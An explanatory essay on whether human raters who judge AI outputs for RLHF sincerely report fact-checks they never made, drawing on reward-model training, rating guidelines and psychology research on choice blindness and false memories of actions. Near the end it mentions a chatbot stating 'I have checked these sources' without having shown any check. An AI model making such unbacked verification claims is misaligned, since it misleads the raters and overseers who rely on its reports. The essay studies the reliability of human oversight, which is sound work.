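# Do human raters confabulate verification when judging AI outputs?

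## How human judgments train AI systems and what counts as a verification report

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge what the chatbots write. A rater (anyone who judges AI outputs for training or testing) typically reads two or more answers to the same request and says which is better. Engineers use many thousands of these judgments to train a second model to score answers automatically, then train the chatbot to write answers that score well. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

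Some of these judgments rest on a check, meaning an act that could reveal an error, such as opening a cited source, running code or redoing a calculation. Raters often say or imply that they made one. Such a report can be false without being a lie, because people can be sincerely wrong about what they have just done. Confabulation is a false account of one's own reasons or actions, given without intent to deceive. Raters who report a check they never made, and believe the report, have confabulated a verification. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, so any estimate has to draw on evidence from related questions and start from a clear idea of what raters report and where their reports go.

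### From the rater's screen to the reward model

Suppose a user asks why medieval bakers stamped their loaves. Answer A is long and fluent, and it cites a nonexistent journal article for its main claim. Answer B is shorter and cites nothing. A rater prefers Answer A and gives the reason as "More detailed, sources checked."

What raters see varies by project. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how workers for Anthropic chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. They could also say how strongly they preferred it, but the researchers used that only to throw out the weakest preferences, and counted every remaining choice equally. OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors filled in a longer form, according to *Training language models to follow instructions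 with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They scored each answer from 1 to 7, answered a set of yes/no questions about it, and then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36, minus any ties, which the researchers dropped.

A more recent and unusually well documented case is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of some 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA. Three to five people independently judged each pair, on a scale running from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction, and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most, discarded the item if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. This filter removes careless votes,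 but it could also remove a careful one. If four people judge the answers about bakers, and only one of them looks for the article, fails to find it and prefers B, that person's vote is the most likely to be dropped.

What comes out is a preference pair: one prompt, two answers and a label saying which answer won. The reward model, the second model mentioned above, learns from a large pile of these. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. A formula that Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, traces to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry turns two such numbers into a probability:

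P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The chance that a rater picks A depends only on the difference between A's score and B's. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 95% when A leads by three.

Training consists of adjusting the reward model so that these probabilities fit the labels. The quantity it minimises, called the loss, is

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))]

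averaged over all the pairs. The loss is a penalty for having given a low probability to what the rater in fact chose. If the reward model starts with A and B level, the penalty for this pair is 0.69. Once A leads by three points it has fallen to 0.05. Had the model begun with B three points ahead, the penalty would have been 3.05. The push on the score gap at each step equals one minus the probability that the model currently gives to the rater's choice, so training presses hardest where model and rater disagree.

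The formula has no variable for whether the rater checked sources, so the term for this pair is the same whether the rater spent ten minutes in a library catalogue or glanced at the length of the two answers. Ouyang and colleagues interpret the gap between two scores as the log odds that a human labeler will prefer one response to the other. Bai and colleagues tested that interpretation by comparing score gaps with choices they had held back from training, and found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the predicted curve very closely. A reward model can therefore predict approval well, but its calibration doesn't show whether the raters had grounds for their approval.

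In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labelled pairs. With these methods too, if a rater prefers answer A because of a false citation, training rewards answers that resemble A.

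### Where raters report checks

A verification report is any statement, tick-box or written reason that implies the rater checked something. The definition includes implied checks because rating forms mostly collect opinions about the answer, and readers have to infer what the rater did.

A rater's written reasons may not show whether the rater checked any facts. Under the guidelines that Wang and colleagues print, raters may use a search engine to validate facts but don't have to. They must leave any fact-checking links out of their reasons, avoid first-person statements, and open with a set phrase saying which response is better and by how much. These rules are reasonable if the goal is uniform text, but they also mean that a rater who opened six sources and one who opened none can both write that the response "is accurate". The researchers found words related to correctness in 49.4% of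 the justifications, rising to 55.1% for code and 62.4% for science and mathematics. These figures measure how often correctness comes up, not how often raters claim to have checked it, because the word list includes "complete", "missing" and "information", and even "accurate" may only record an impression.

Factuality ratings and tick-boxes record even less about what the rater checked. The same guidelines have raters score correctness from 1 to 5, with the top score reserved for answers free of false or misleading information, and tick a box marked "Contains incorrect information" where it applies. A tick is informative, but an empty box could mean either that the rater looked and found nothing wrong or that the rater didn't look. Ouyang and colleagues used a form with a yes/no item for "Hallucination", which they applied to tasks such as summarising a supplied text. Everything needed to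 check those answers was already on the screen, whereas the rater has to consult other sources to check the article about bakers.

A second reader's sign-off is a report about someone else's work. A reviewer who marks a colleague's judgment "reviewed" seems to vouch for the facts, but may have read only the colleague's reason and found it sensible. Wang and colleagues mention manual reviews of this general kind in an earlier dataset of the series. When three to five people instead rate the same pair independently, none of them vouches for another. Their agreement isn't evidence of checking either, because they may all have trusted the same citation without looking it up.

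Red-teamers attack a model to bring out harmful behaviour. In the study by Bai and colleagues, they picked the more harmful of two replies, which is just a preference judgment that selects the worse reply instead of the better one. A written red-team report can also claim, for instance, that the model gave working instructions for something dangerous. "Working" implies a test that the red-teamer may have had neither the means nor the permission to run. Ouyang and colleagues had a related difficulty when they asked labelers to mark potentially harmful outputs, and they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output.

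Whether a missing check matters depends on how the designers interpret the rater's judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about some fact, or hold a kind of authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave. If raters are asked only which answer they prefer, they can reply truthfully without checking either one. But if the designers treat a preference for answer A as evidence that A is true, they are relying on a check the rater may never have made. Raters can also answer Coyne's sample question for the evidence role, "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?", by reporting what they believe, without looking anything up.

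This is why an unverified approval is defined here by how people use it. It is a favourable judgment given without the check that people assume it rests on, whatever the rater believes. Early projects often promised little checking. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers put helpfulness above truthfulness when producing training data, though they reversed the order for final evaluations. Bai and colleagues did not expect their workers to do much fact-checking.

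### How much human judgment is left

Human raters now share the work with machines. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert says that AI feedback, in which one model judges another's answers, became the default after some early debate. Price helps explain why, since one human preference costs an estimated $1 to $10 or more and a model's costs less than a cent. Some domains need no human or model judge, because a program can pair a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one, or test whether an answer followed an instruction to use only lower-case letters.

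AI companies still use human annotators, though. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material used after the initial training stage. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind says what share of its data comes from people.

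Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Lambert's lecture cites studies in which the best mixture sent most comparisons to an AI judge and the hard ones to people. If the large laboratories do the same, which is only a guess, human raters will increasingly see the items that take longest to check properly.

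### What "sources checked" may mean

The rater who approved the answer about bakers wrote "sources checked" in the note, but the article does not exist. That note could have come about in at least four ways.

1. **The check was real.** The rater looked the article up, landed on a similar title by the same supposed author, and took it for the right one. The report is true and the judgment is still wrong.
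2. **The rater skipped the check and knows it.** Perhaps the pay was per item and the box needed filling. This is a knowing shortcut, and the report is a lie, if often a small one.
3. **The rater skipped the check and believes it took place.** Perhaps the rater opened sources for the previous five items, or meant to open this one and remembers the intention as the act. This is confabulated verification.
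4. **The words never described an act.** By "sources checked" the rater meant that the citations looked right. Asked directly, this rater would say without embarrassment that no link was opened.

Real cases will not always fit these categories neatly. A rater may have opened two of four sources, or be only fairly sure of having opened any. A rater who knowingly reports a check that never happened may, days later, sincerely remember doing it. What counts is the rater's belief when making the report.

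With that settled, the quantity in question is a simple fraction:

confabulated verification rate = (verification reports that are false and believed) / (all verification reports)

In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 verification reports follow real checks, 150 are knowing shortcuts, 50 are false and believed, and 100 are loosely worded. The rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Loosely worded reports count in the denominator because a reader would still take them to mean that someone had opened the sources, but they don't count in the numerator because the rater holds no false belief about having done so. This rate is easily confused with the share of believed reports among the 300 with no check behind them, which is 17% and measures how often a missing check is an honest mistake. The fraction excludes approvals that come with no report, even where nobody checked anything.

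The tempting shortcut is to count wrong labels. Give raters answers with planted errors, meaning known mistakes inserted on purpose, and see how many they approve while reporting a check. Let s be the share of raters who skip the check and approve anyway, and m the chance that a real check misses the error. Then, if every approval comes with a report,

share of faulty answers approved = s + (1 − s) × m

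Suppose raters approve 20% of the faulty answers. Perhaps a fifth of the raters skipped the check and real checks never fail, or everybody checked and a check misses one error in five, or a tenth skipped and real checks miss one error in nine. All three explanations fit exactly, because the approval rate alone can't determine both s, the share of raters who skipped, and the rate at which real checks miss errors. Even if s were known, we still wouldn't know how many of the skippers were lying, speaking loosely, or sincerely mistaken.

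In a preference pair, the label may be right even if the winning answer contains errors, because that answer only has to be better than its rival. In one example from the guidelines of Wang and colleagues, raters should rank an answer with two errors of detail above an answer with one error, because that one error concerns what the user asked about. A rater who had looked for the article on bakers and found it missing might still prefer A if B explained the stamps wrongly.

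A correct label can also accompany a false report. If the article had been genuine, a rater who never opened it but sincerely remembered doing so would have given a correct label, and checking that label against the right answer would not have exposed the false report. Detecting such a case requires a record of what the rater did and some way of learning what the rater believed.

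## Choice blindness and invented reasons as evidence for sincere confabulation

To find out whether someone sincerely believes a false report, an investigator has to know what really happened. Psychologists therefore control what influences a person's choice, or secretly change its outcome, and then ask the person to explain the choice. Many people give fluent explanations that can't be right, apparently without meaning to deceive. The case that raters sincerely confabulate starts from these experiments.

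### The stockings experiment

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a supposed consumer survey in a shop, where they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. The researchers found this position effect by accident while trying to study the effect of smell. They suggest that people who are used to shopping around hold off on choosing the first things they see.

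When the interviewer asked the shoppers why they had chosen that pair, nobody mentioned its position on the table. Knit, sheerness and weave seem like natural reasons for liking stockings, as Nisbett and Wilson point out, but position doesn't. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had played a part, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly lead someone to such a choice, and report that instead of consulting a memory of how they decided. Their ideas of what is plausible may come from explicit rules ("I stopped because the light changed"), assumptions shared by everyone around them, patterns they think they have noticed in their own behaviour, or a loose resemblance between cause and effect. Someone who says "I liked the people" when asked about a party may only have worked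 out why people in general enjoy parties and checked that no personal enemies were there. Working this out may feel like looking inward, so someone who reports the result isn't lying.

If people infer their reasons in this way, outsiders should be able to guess them. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by varying five details in a job applicant's file, such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. Readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had swayed them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed the effect of each detail from a one-line description. Their guesses correlated with the readers' accounts at between 0.77 and 0.99. For judgments of intelligence, both groups' answers correlated closely with the details' actual effects (0.94 and 0.98). For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' accounts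 correlated weakly or negatively with the actual effects (between −0.31 and 0.14).

So whether the readers were right depended on whether common sense was right. A verification report can likewise be true without being based on memory. If the raters on a project nearly always open the sources, "I opened the sources" will usually be true even when it comes from a rater who is only assuming it.

Researchers have disputed ever since how far these results support the theory. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that the shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish, and that people in several of their studies may have been right that some other influence mattered more. Each correlation in the job-applicant study rests on only five details, and critics who reanalysed the data concluded that readers did have some access to their own thinking. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a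 philosophical article, argues that sceptics confuse a mental process with its causes. On this view, a shopper who chose the last pair because it felt softer, and says so, describes the decision correctly and is ignorant only of why it felt softer.

The original debate stalled in the 1980s. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, argue that this was partly because nobody could say what a genuine report of one's reasons should look like, so nobody could show that a given report fell short of it. Their method provides a comparison by asking the same people to explain choices they made and choices they didn't make.

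### The swapped photographs

An experimenter holds up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant points to the one they find more attractive. Each photograph has a second card hidden behind it, showing the other face. The experimenter lays the pictures face down and slides one across the table. Usually it is the picture the participant chose. On a swapped trial it is the hidden card showing the rejected face, and the experimenter's sleeve covers the chosen picture. After about two seconds the participant picks up the card, and the experimenter asks why they chose that face.

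Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, ran this experiment with 120 people. Each saw 15 pairs, with swaps on the seventh, tenth and fourteenth, and explained six choices, three of them swapped. Some had two seconds to look at each pair, some five, and some as long as they liked. The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, leaving 354 swaps.

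Participants gave some sign of noticing at the time on 46 of those swaps, or 13%. The share of participants who noticed at least one swap must be at least that high. Even with unlimited time and a less similar set of faces, the figure for swaps was at most 27%. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed everyone with increasingly pointed questions. Adding every swap that people identified in these interviews brought the total across all conditions to no more than 26%. The researchers called the effect choice blindness, meaning that people fail to report that someone has replaced their choice with the option they rejected.

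The interviews are also the best evidence that people were sincere. When the researchers described a hypothetical experiment with swapped faces to participants who had voiced no suspicion, 84% of those who had missed every swap thought they would have noticed. Many were surprised to learn what had happened, and some could hardly believe it. This evidence isn't conclusive, since some people may notice a swap and say nothing, but it makes it hard to believe that most of them were knowingly playing along.

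The researchers then compared the reasons people gave for real and for swapped choices. Three judges, who did not know which was which, scored the transcripts from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty, and the scores did not differ. The length of the reasons, the amount of laughter, the use of past or present tense, and the number of people who could give no reason did not differ either. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of those explanations.

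Some of the reasons were demonstrably invented. Someone who had chosen a blonde woman and received a picture of a dark-haired one might say they had chosen her for her dark hair, which can't have been the reason for the original choice. A few reasons matched the original choice instead, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman praised her smile. The researchers put a reason in either of these groups only if all the judges agreed. Many reasons, such as "she has a nice face", would have fitted anyone.

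In 2006, Johansson and colleagues looked more closely at wording, using new transcripts from 80 people that contained 228 reasons for real choices and 163 for swaps that had gone unnoticed. They counted hedges, pauses, nouns, adjectives, pronouns and other features. In long explanations only, people used slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives about faces they had really chosen. Neither difference appeared in the earlier transcripts, and two or three such differences would be expected by chance among some fifty comparisons. The team also checked for a sign of lying found in earlier research, which is that liars use words like "I" and "my" less often. People used these words about as often for swapped choices as for real ones. This is consistent with sincerity, though pronoun counts are a crude test for lying.

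Reasons that look the same whether or not the choice was real could mean that ordinary explanations are largely invented too, a radical possibility that Johansson and colleagues raise in their 2005 paper. A more modest reading is that real and invented reasons differ in ways that don't show up in the wording. On either reading, the fluency, detail and confidence of a rater's written justification are poor evidence that the stated reason is what moved the rater.

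### Moral opinions and later preferences

People may lose track of such choices because it matters little to them which stranger is prettier. Lars Hall and colleagues addressed this possibility in 2012 with a survey on moral and political questions, which Cochran (2015) describes in *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*. Passers-by in a park rated how far they agreed with statements such as one that the government ought to be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly attached over a second set. When people turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed the second set. The ratings stayed in place, so a person who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to agree strongly that it should be permitted.

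The researchers then asked participants to explain some of their answers. Participants caught fewer than half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position. Still, 31% rejected both reversed answers, so many people do retain an opinion they have just written down.

An invented reason can also change what people choose later. In a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues, again as Cochran reports it, people chose between the same pairs of faces twice. They made the same choice the second time on 93% of ordinary pairs, but on only 57% of pairs where the experimenter had swapped the picture in the first round. When they hadn't noticed the swap, they repeated their original choice only 43% of the time, so more often than not they now preferred the face they had first rejected.

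Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, ran a computer version with 32 people in Singapore, who typed their reasons. Participants reported 27 of 160 swaps (16.9%) at the time, close to the original 13%. But when the researchers asked at the end whether the task had had any problems, the number of people who had mentioned a swap at some point rose from 12 to 24 of the 32 (75%). Taya and colleagues caution that some of the late reports may be guesses. Others may come from people who noticed a swap at the time but didn't say so.

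They also measured how much more attractive people found the face they had chosen than the one they had rejected. About six minutes after the choices, the average gap (in standard deviations of each person's own ratings) was 0.68 for pairs that people had not explained, 0.91 for pairs where they had explained their real choice, and 0.38 where they had explained a swapped one. People's ratings had shifted towards the face they believed they had picked. Two weeks later the three gaps were practically equal, at 0.54, 0.58 and 0.55. Even without a swap, people at first favoured the chosen face more strongly after explaining their choice. Raters who have to justify every label may likewise become surer of their labels, at least for a while, without having learned anything new about the answers.

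### Altered records of what people said they saw

The participants in the studies so far were explaining their preferences and opinions. A verification report is about the past, and in that respect it is more like testimony. Some researchers have studied testimony by altering people's records of what they had reported earlier.

*(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) reviews one such experiment, in which people rated how often they suffered from psychological symptoms such as poor concentration. The experimenters then raised some of the ratings and asked people to justify them. More than 60% failed to notice the change. A week later, those people rated the altered symptoms as more frequent than the unaltered ones.

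In Cochran's own experiment on eyewitnesses, participants watched a three-minute slideshow in which a thief steals a woman's wallet, then answered ten questions about it on 15-point scales, such as how tall the thief was. Later they saw their answers again, but Cochran had moved three of them by four points, so that a thief of 5'10" became 6'0" or 5'8". Half the participants believed the answers were their own, and half believed they were someone else's. Finally, everyone answered the ten questions again.

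Across the 165 people in the analysis, answers that Cochran had altered shifted by about one point on average towards the false version. When people changed one of these answers, they moved in the false direction 81.5% of the time. Cochran called this "memory blindness", a term that became better known through a 2016 journal article by Cochran and colleagues. The article's first experiment used the same slideshow procedure, according to Scientific American's *Do You Suffer from Memory Blindness?* In *Self-delivered misinformation*, other researchers had people justify altered answers about an event they had witnessed. They report that people accepted the altered answers as their own and later remembered the event accordingly. They suggest that people become the source of their own misinformation by defending an answer they never gave.

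This is closer to the rater's situation than a swapped face is. The rater who approved an answer about medieval bakers with the note "sources checked" may have added the note out of habit, or the software may have filled it in by default. If a supervisor asked about it a week later, the rater could take the note for an honest record and sincerely explain having looked the journal up. A false record could therefore produce a false belief, though the false record itself would still need explaining.

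However, a shift of one point on a 15-point scale is small, and whether a rater opened the source is a yes-or-no matter. Cochran says that the effect still needed testing on all-or-nothing details, such as whether a jacket was green or blue. Believing that the false answers were their own also didn't make people more susceptible to them. On one measure the answers distorted memories more when they seemed to come from another participant, and on the other their apparent source made no difference. Ordinary suggestion may therefore explain the result without any special trust in one's own records. Everybody in the experiment had also watched the slideshow, so the false memories were about its details, not about having watched it.

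### From invented reasons to invented checks

The argument that takes these findings from the laboratory to the rating platform can be set out as follows.

1. People often give false reasons for their choices and believe them.
2. They arrive at these reasons by working out what would plausibly explain such a choice, and not by remembering how they made it.
3. For a rater who has approved an answer, "I checked the sources" is a highly plausible explanation of the approval.
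4. **(The weakest premise.)** People fill in what they did in the same way as they fill in why they chose.
5. Therefore some raters will sincerely report checks that they never made.

The first premise is well supported, at least for the swaps where people cited features that only the face they had rejected had. The second is Nisbett and Wilson's theory, which is reasonable but contested. The third seems safe wherever a project's guidelines require raters to check before they approve. A 2026 study has since tried the swap on people rating AI-written text.

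The fourth premise is different because giving a false reason for a choice differs from falsely claiming to have done something. "I chose her for her earrings" describes an influence that nobody can observe and that the speaker may never have been in a position to know. "I opened the article" describes an event that would have taken time and a movement of the rater's hand, and a page either appeared on the screen or didn't.

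Nisbett and Wilson's data show that people can remember what they did and still be wrong about how it affected them. In another of their studies, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of people giving the target word rose from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had chosen Tide, students said that it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all of them could still recite nearly all of the pairs. A rater like these students would know whether they had opened the article, but might be wrong about whether it influenced their verdict.

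A newer experiment, *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), provides similar evidence. People confidently rejected a face they had wanted when they had reached it through a wrong movement, apparently because they relied more on what their hand had done than on which face they had preferred. This suggests that people may keep better track of their actions than of their choices, although a hand movement from a moment ago is much easier to remember than a search made forty items earlier.

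Even if all the premises held, the percentages would not carry over to raters. In the 2005 study, people let 87% of swaps pass, but an experimenter had arranged every swap, so the figure doesn't measure how often raters have a false report to explain. The figure also varies with the setting. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues staged a computer failure halfway through the task and had an actor fix it either confidently or ineptly. On the next swap, 44% of the people who had watched the inept repair reported that something was wrong, compared with 11% of those who had watched the confident one. By the swap after that, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

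The fourth premise looks most plausible when the memory of the act is faint and the belief about one's usual practice is strong. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to get worse with delay, because people forget even events they could have described at the time. A rater asked at the end of a long shift about an item from that morning may remember almost nothing beyond approving it, but may justifiably believe "I always open the sources". "Sources checked" is then both a reason for the approval and a claim about an act, and the rater could arrive at it by the kind of inference Nisbett and Wilson describe. Experiments with stockings and photographs can't show whether people fill gaps in their memory of what they did with what they usually do, or only meant to do. Answering that requires evidence about memory for actions.

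## False memories of one's own actions as evidence for sincere confabulation

People sometimes remember doing things they never did, even simple things like breaking a toothpick or dragging a picture across a screen. Experiments on these false memories support the weakest premise in the argument above, that people confabulate what they did as well as why they made a choice. But the experiments support it only under certain conditions, which don't always hold for raters.

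### How people work out where a memory came from

The usual explanation for false memories of one's own actions is the source-monitoring framework, which Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out in 1993. Source monitoring means deciding whether a memory came from doing, seeing, imagining or being told something. According to the framework, people infer a memory's source later from what the memory is like, rather than storing the memory with a label for its source. Bücken, Otgaar and colleagues explain in *Can false denials turn fact into fiction?* (2022) that memories of real events usually contain more sights, sounds and surroundings, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. People also consider whether the event is plausible and fits what else they know.

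Suppose someone asks the rater who approved the answer about medieval bakers whether they looked up the article. The rater may recall its title, the journal's name and a feeling of having settled the matter, but all of these could have come just as easily from reading the answer as from opening the article. If the rater also remembers a slow-loading page or a paywall, they can tell that they looked it up. Otherwise, they have to judge by whether it seems plausible that they did.

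Lange, Hollins and Bach (2017), in *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall*, list three ways this inference can fail. People may not have taken in enough detail at the time, they may not examine the details when they try to remember, or the details may fit both sources. All three could affect a hurried rater with a dozen similar browser tabs open.

*Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* (Puddifoot and Bortolotti, 2018) argues that these errors are a by-product of memory systems that mostly serve people well. People use some of the same systems to remember the past and to imagine the future, and they partly reconstruct what they remember. In one experiment it describes, people spent ten minutes in an office and afterwards recalled objects that offices usually contain but this one didn't. A rater who knows what a check usually involves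 could similarly remember doing one that they never did.

A rater can confabulate verification without having a full false memory of it, because the rater only has to believe the report. Brewin and Andrews (2016), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, distinguish believing that an event happened from recollecting it. In one study they review, two-thirds of people seemed to claim memories of film footage of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn's assassination, although no such footage exists. More detailed questions showed that 80% of these claims described a belief rather than a recollection. Brewin and Andrews also cite research in which an event's plausibility strongly predicted whether people believed it had happened, but only weakly predicted whether they could recollect it. Conscientious raters would find it very plausible that they had opened a link, so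 they could believe they had done so without recollecting it.

### Actions that people only imagined

In *Imagination inflation for action events* (1998), Goff and Roediger had people listen to simple instructions such as "Break the toothpick", carry out some of them and imagine carrying out others. In a second session, between ten minutes and two weeks later, the participants imagined performing various actions one, three or five times each. Finally, they had to identify the actions from the first session and say whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one. The more often they had imagined an action in the second session, the more likely they were to say, wrongly, that they had performed it in the first. This effect, which psychologists call imagination inflation, occurred even with actions that had not come up in the first session.

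Thomas and Loftus (2002) found a similar increase among 210 people in *Creating bizarre false memories through imagination*, which included odd actions such as sitting on dice. In *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?*, researchers had people perform or imagine actions during a walk around a campus. Two weeks later, some people falsely remembered performing actions they had imagined only once.

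A rater who intends to check something can end up in a similar position. On the fortieth item of a shift, the rater notices the citation about bakers and decides to open it after reading the rest of the answer. Deciding this involves thinking, at least briefly, about opening it. The rest reads well, so the rater approves the answer without opening the citation. An hour later, the rater may mistake the memory of planning to open it for a memory of having done so.

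That step is an inference, though. The participants in these experiments imagined their actions because someone told them to, often repeatedly, and the researchers did not test what happens when people intend to act and then don't. A rater may remember that a planned check is unfinished instead of misremembering it as done. The effect can also be small. Brewin and Andrews found that imagining a childhood event only slightly raised people's belief that it had happened, and on average they still thought it unlikely. In some tasks, imagining reduces false memories. People who read that a karate champion hit a cinder block often remember reading that the champion broke it, but *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences* (Maraver, Lapa and colleagues, 2021) reports fewer errors of this kind when people imagined what they read.

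### Actions that people watched

Watching someone else act can have the same effect, which Isabel Lindner and colleagues named in *Observation Inflation* (2010). Participants performed some simple actions, then watched videos of another person performing actions, including some that the participants had not performed. Two weeks later, they were much more likely to falsely claim to have performed an action if they had watched it. Warning them about the effect did not prevent it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *False Memories of Self-Performance Result From Watching Others' Actions*.

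Lindner, Schain and colleagues (2012), in *When Do We Confuse Self and Other in Action Memory?*, repeated the procedure with 58 students. Each student performed 20 actions with real objects, such as unlocking a lock, and read out instructions for 20 others. They then watched half of each set on video, five times each. Two weeks later, students who had watched an actor with fair skin like their own claimed to have performed 27% of the actions they had read about and watched, compared with 6% of those they had only read about. Students in every group claimed to have performed 1% to 2% of the new actions.

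The students also failed to claim many actions they had performed. When they had not seen an action again on video, they recognised it as their own only 46% to 58% of the time, depending on the group. Raters questioned after a similar gap would probably forget many real checks, so they could fail to report some checks and also report others that never happened.

Lindner and colleagues attribute the effect to motor simulation. On this account, watching someone turn a key activates some of the brain processes that the observer would use to turn it, which leaves traces of movement in memory that feel like the observer's own. As evidence, they report that the fair-skinned students claimed fewer of the watched actions as their own (18%) when the actor had dark skin, and they cite research in which people simulated the movements of other ethnic groups less. When the actor wore black gloves, and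 so looked even less like them, the students claimed 24%. The researchers conclude that the actor's different appearance does not explain the reduction, but the effect with gloves did not differ significantly from that in either of the other groups.

If motor simulation is the whole explanation, people should mainly mistake others' actions for their own, rather than the reverse, because a memory of someone else's action would contain misleading traces of movement while a memory of one's own would contain nothing to suggest another person. Making observers move while they watch should also reduce the errors. Lange and colleagues tested both predictions by having pairs of people take turns forming letters and shapes with their bodies. The next day, one group tried to recall their own poses and another their partners'. In the second of three experiments, people recalling their own poses included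 15% of their partner's, while people recalling their partner's included 19% of their own. Walking on the spot while watching made no clear difference.

The one-way version of the account was therefore poorly supported. Movement may still play a part, because in some earlier studies observers made fewer errors when they had to make conflicting movements. Neszmélyi and Pfister (2024), in *Observation inflation as source confusion*, suggest that traces of movement may help people recognise that a memory involves an action, but not decide whose action it was.

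The dispute matters for raters who watch an AI system work. If the effect depended on seeing a human body move, an AI agent opening web pages would be unlikely to produce it. Neszmélyi and Pfister tested something close to this case. Participants recruited online through Prolific used a mouse to drag pictures of some objects into a box. For other objects, they told an artificial agent called SAM to do the dragging and watched it happen. For the rest, they only read the instruction. Each person encountered eight objects in each condition, and the movements were practically the same for every object.

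In the first experiment, the researchers asked people a day later whether they had performed each action, yes or no. The 49 people in the analysis said they had performed 62% of the actions that SAM had performed and 47% of those they had only read about. In the second experiment, 65 people chose from four answers instead.

| What the person had done | "Performed" | "Commanded" | "Read" | "New" |
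|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragged the object | 51% | 26% | 18% | 5% |
| Told SAM to drag it | 26% | 48% | 24% | 3% |
| Read the instruction | 21% | 27% | 49% | 4% |
| Never seen the object | 2% | 2% | 4% | 91% |

(Rounding stops some rows from adding up to 100%.)

People claimed 26% of SAM's actions as their own, and they credited SAM with their own actions just as often. They also claimed 21% of the actions they had only read about, and the difference from the 26% for SAM's actions narrowly missed statistical significance. So working alongside an AI agent could lead a rater to claim its checks, but reading about an action may make someone almost as likely to claim it.

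The form of the question seems to have mattered more. People falsely claimed to have performed 47% of the actions they had only read about when asked a yes/no question, and 21% when they had four answers to choose from. Different groups answered the two versions, but they saw the same materials. Neszmélyi and Pfister think that people who recognised an object but weren't sure how they had encountered it may have tended to answer "Yes, I performed it". A rating form with a single box for "sources checked" resembles the yes/no version.

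These percentages are easy to misread as confabulation rates. They show how often people claim an act they didn't perform, not what share of their reports is false and believed. To get from one to the other, let p be the share of items on which a rater really makes the check, h the chance that the rater reports a real check, and f the chance that the rater sincerely reports a check that never happened. If nobody lies or speaks loosely,

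share of reports that are false = (1 − p) × f / [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

With the figures for dragging and reading (h = 0.51 and f = 0.21), 4% of the checks a rater reports would be false if the rater checks 90% of items, and 29% would be false if the rater checks half of them. These percentages only illustrate the formula, since h and f come from near-identical mouse movements that people tried to remember a day later. Still, they show that the same weakness of memory can produce very different rates of false reports, depending on how often raters check.

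Observation inflation also depends on attention to the action, according to an experiment with 54 people in *Attentive Observation Is Essential for the Misattribution of Agency to Self-Performance* (Kashihara, Kanayama and colleagues, 2017). Some participants watched the actor's movements, while others watched irrelevant objects in the background. A rater who follows an AI agent from page to page is therefore more at risk than one who lets its log scroll past. A chatbot that merely writes "I have checked these sources" has shown the rater no action, so its statement is closer to the instructions people only read, or to a suggestion.

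### Actions that belong to a routine

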